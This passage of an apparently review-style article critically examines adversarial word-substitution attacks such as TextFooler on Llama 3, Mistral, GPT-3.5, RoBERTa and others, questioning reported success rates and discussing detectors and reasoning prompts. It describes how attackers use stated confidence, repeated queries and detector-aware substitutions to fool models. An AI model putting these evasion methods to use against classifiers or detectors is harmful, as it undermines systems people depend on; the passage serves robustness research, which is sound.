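| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 60.2 | 1.7 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9 | 3.6 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral, AG News | 66.0 | – | 26.4 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
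| Mistral, StrategyQA | 59.9 | 1.2 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 39.3 |

On the same SST-2 texts, the same Llama 3 model loses almost none of its correct answers under one attack and a fifth of them under another. Using confidence doesn't always give an attack a large advantage, though. For Mistral on SST-2, the advantage over TextHoaxer is less than two points, which is within sampling error.

Even the strongest of these attacks tries only a limited number of substitutions. It changes at most five words, which it picks at random instead of by importance, and its successful attempts took an average of 11 to 43 queries, depending on the model and dataset. TextFooler needed more than a thousand queries to attack BERT on IMDB reviews, which are much longer. When Formento and colleagues let the attack change more words and try more synonyms for each, the success rate rose, most of all on AG News. The figures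 in the table are therefore better read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

The StrategyQA results also need caution, because a clean accuracy of 60% on yes/no questions is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets 60% right, and two thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Small changes to the wording can easily change a guess, which may be why this dataset has the highest attack success rates.

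Some successful attacks also depend on replacements that a reader might reject. In one example, the attack changes a description of a film from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and the model's answer changes from positive to negative. The new text loses most of the original's praise, so it is debatable whether the model made an error.

Llama 3's low accuracy on unaltered AG News items is a bigger practical problem than the attack. The prompted model classifies 62% of them correctly, compared with about 94% for fine-tuned BERT models. The earlier RoBERTa model that combined prompt-based fine-tuning with adversarial training had 62.7% accuracy even under TextFooler, about the same as Llama 3 without an attack. The unusual prompt, which asked for 20 guesses per text, may have lowered Llama 3's accuracy, and a larger model would probably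 do better.

Formento and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found it more robust than the two small models, even though its stated confidence was more accurate, which should have helped the attacker. This is consistent with stronger models being harder to fool, but GPT-4o differs from the others in much more than size.

Refusing to state a confidence would not fully protect a model, because an attacker can estimate the confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In tests by Formento and colleagues, 20 repetitions gave an estimate of about the same quality but required 20 times as many queries. They suggest, but did not test, watching for long series of nearly identical texts from one user or adding adversarial texts to the model's instruction training.

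Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler to lower a model's stated confidence, whether or not its answer changes. They ran the attack on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5, using StrategyQA, medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Averaged over all models, datasets and prompts, the attack changed 22% of correct answers.

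When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, the attack changed 10% to 25% of Llama 3's correct answers and 1% to 6% of GPT-3.5's. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell only from 94.7% to 94.4%, but 5.6% of its correct answers changed. Stated confidence therefore seems to be an imperfect guide to how close a model is to an error, and an attacker who could see the real probabilities might do considerably better.

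### A reported success rate of zero

By contrast, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa and TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, while TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 93.75%. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow conclude that some language models have developed effective defences.

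The result for RoBERTa rests on only seven attacks, because Gidatkar and colleagues drew 20 texts and the model misclassified 13 of them before any attack. Even if the attack's true success rate were 35%, all seven attacks would fail about one time in 20. The paper's summary table also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20%, instead of the 35% implied by these counts, and the paper doesn't report the number of texts for Flan-T5.

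The clean accuracies suggest that the models weren't working properly. BERT classified 48 of 100 texts correctly in a two-class task, about what guessing would achieve, while a fine-tuned BERT gets more than 90% right on this dataset. The attack overturned 45 of those 48 answers, but this result doesn't measure how robust a trained BERT classifier is.

The zeros could have the same cause. A classifier that gives every text the same label is useless, but it is right whenever that label is correct, and no substitution can change its answer, so attacks on it would have a success rate of zero. Gidatkar and colleagues don't report how often each model chose each class, so this remains a guess.

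Other experiments make it very unlikely that the model is truly invulnerable. TextFooler succeeded on 95% of IMDB reviews for a normally fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded on 89% for a Flan-T5 of roughly the size used here. Success rates vary between attacks, but the choice of model alone does not adequately explain a drop from around 90% to zero.

The attacker makes the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa, and the model had no added defence. Gidatkar and colleagues, however, also treat these queries as the computation that a strong defence requires.

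### Counting only valid and undetected attacks

Weak tests can also err in the other direction and make models look too fragile. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, attacked 19 fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters. They argue that an attack should count as a success only if the altered text keeps its original label and also gets past a detector. If C is the set of texts the model first classified correctly and x′ is the altered version of x, their success rate is

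$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') \neq y\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{label of } x' = y\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{detector accepts } x'\big]$$

where each factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4 judged whether the label had survived. The detector was a BERT model that they trained to tell original texts from TextFooler's versions. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of unaltered texts on MultiNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

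By this measure, TextFooler's success rate on MultiNLI against GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6%. The detector probably accounts for most of the drop. For three of the five attacks, on average across the models, about 40% of the altered MultiNLI texts no longer had their original label. For example, if an attack fools a model on 95 of 100 texts and 40 of those have a new label, 55 remain, and the detector would have to catch 49 of them to bring the rate down to 6%.

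The comparison favours the defender because the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, and the attacker chose replacements without taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew about the detector could test each replacement against it as well. Gupta and colleagues did find that the detector caught 40% to 84% of the valid texts from most other attacks on MultiNLI, though it caught a smaller share of those from BAE.

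Using GPT-4 as the judge is a further difficulty. If a synonym fools GPT-4 in the same way as it fools the target, GPT-4 reports a changed label and the attack no longer counts, although a human reader would see an error. Using a prompted model as the judge therefore assumes some of the robustness that researchers want to measure. Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. Having people judge a sample of the attacks it rejected would show whether those errors are mostly in one direction.

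Detectors are still a promising option for prompted classifiers because a developer can place one in front of a chat model without access to its weights. Adversarial training needs that access or the provider's cooperation. Developers could rely on a detector's success rate only after testing it against attacks designed to evade it.

### Reasoning before the answer

A chat model can also write out its reasoning before choosing a class. This might make it less sensitive to single words, since it can first restate what the text means. The evidence from these studies is mixed, and much of it comes from weak comparisons.

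Obadinma and Zhu ran their version of TextFooler with four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3.5's correct answers that the attack overturned.

| Prompt | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 4.9 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| State a confidence for every step, then answer | 17.4 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Reason several times and take the most common answer | 19.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |

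Reasoning made GPT-3.5 easier to attack on two of the three datasets and made little difference on the third. But the prompts also changed how much information the attacker received. On TruthfulQA, the attack lowered the stated confidence on 3.5% of questions when the model answered directly and on 44.5% when it gave a confidence for every step. An attacker who rarely sees the confidence change has little to guide the search, which may explain some of the apparent robustness of the direct prompt. Random variation between sampled answers could also explain some of the changes in the last row.

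The corresponding figures for Llama 3 are of little use. When the model reasoned step by step, the attack overturned 14.3% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA, but the published percentages imply that it had answered only seven of 200 questions correctly, so the 14.3% is a single changed answer. A model that answers directly gets well over half of the same questions right, so the reasoning prompt or the way the software read the answers was probably faulty.

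Otmakhova and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and three ordinary chat models. Across all edits to SST-2 sentences, answers switched between right and wrong on 3.6% of texts for GPT-5 and 4.4% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 4.2% to 8.0% for the chat models. The reasoning models did worse than the chat models when the task was to find names, with answers switching on 9.3% and 13.0% of texts, compared with 6.4% to 7.5%.

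These comparisons may be unfair to the reasoning models. They ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers vary even when the text stays the same, while the other models ran at 0 and were close to deterministic. Some of the reasoning models' changed answers may therefore be due to random sampling rather than the edits. Running each unaltered text several times would have shown how many.

Otmakhova and colleagues also tested whether it would help to tell GPT-5 what kind of change they had made to each text. On average over six tasks, the share of changed answers fell by only 0.2 points, and for concept edits to the SST-2 sentences it stayed the same.

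An older experiment by Gupta and colleagues also found little benefit from reasoning, on a different kind of test. They gave Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters groups of nearly identical texts, many with different right answers, and measured the share of groups it got entirely right. This share did not rise on any dataset when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Taking the most common of several reasoned answers raised it on only two.
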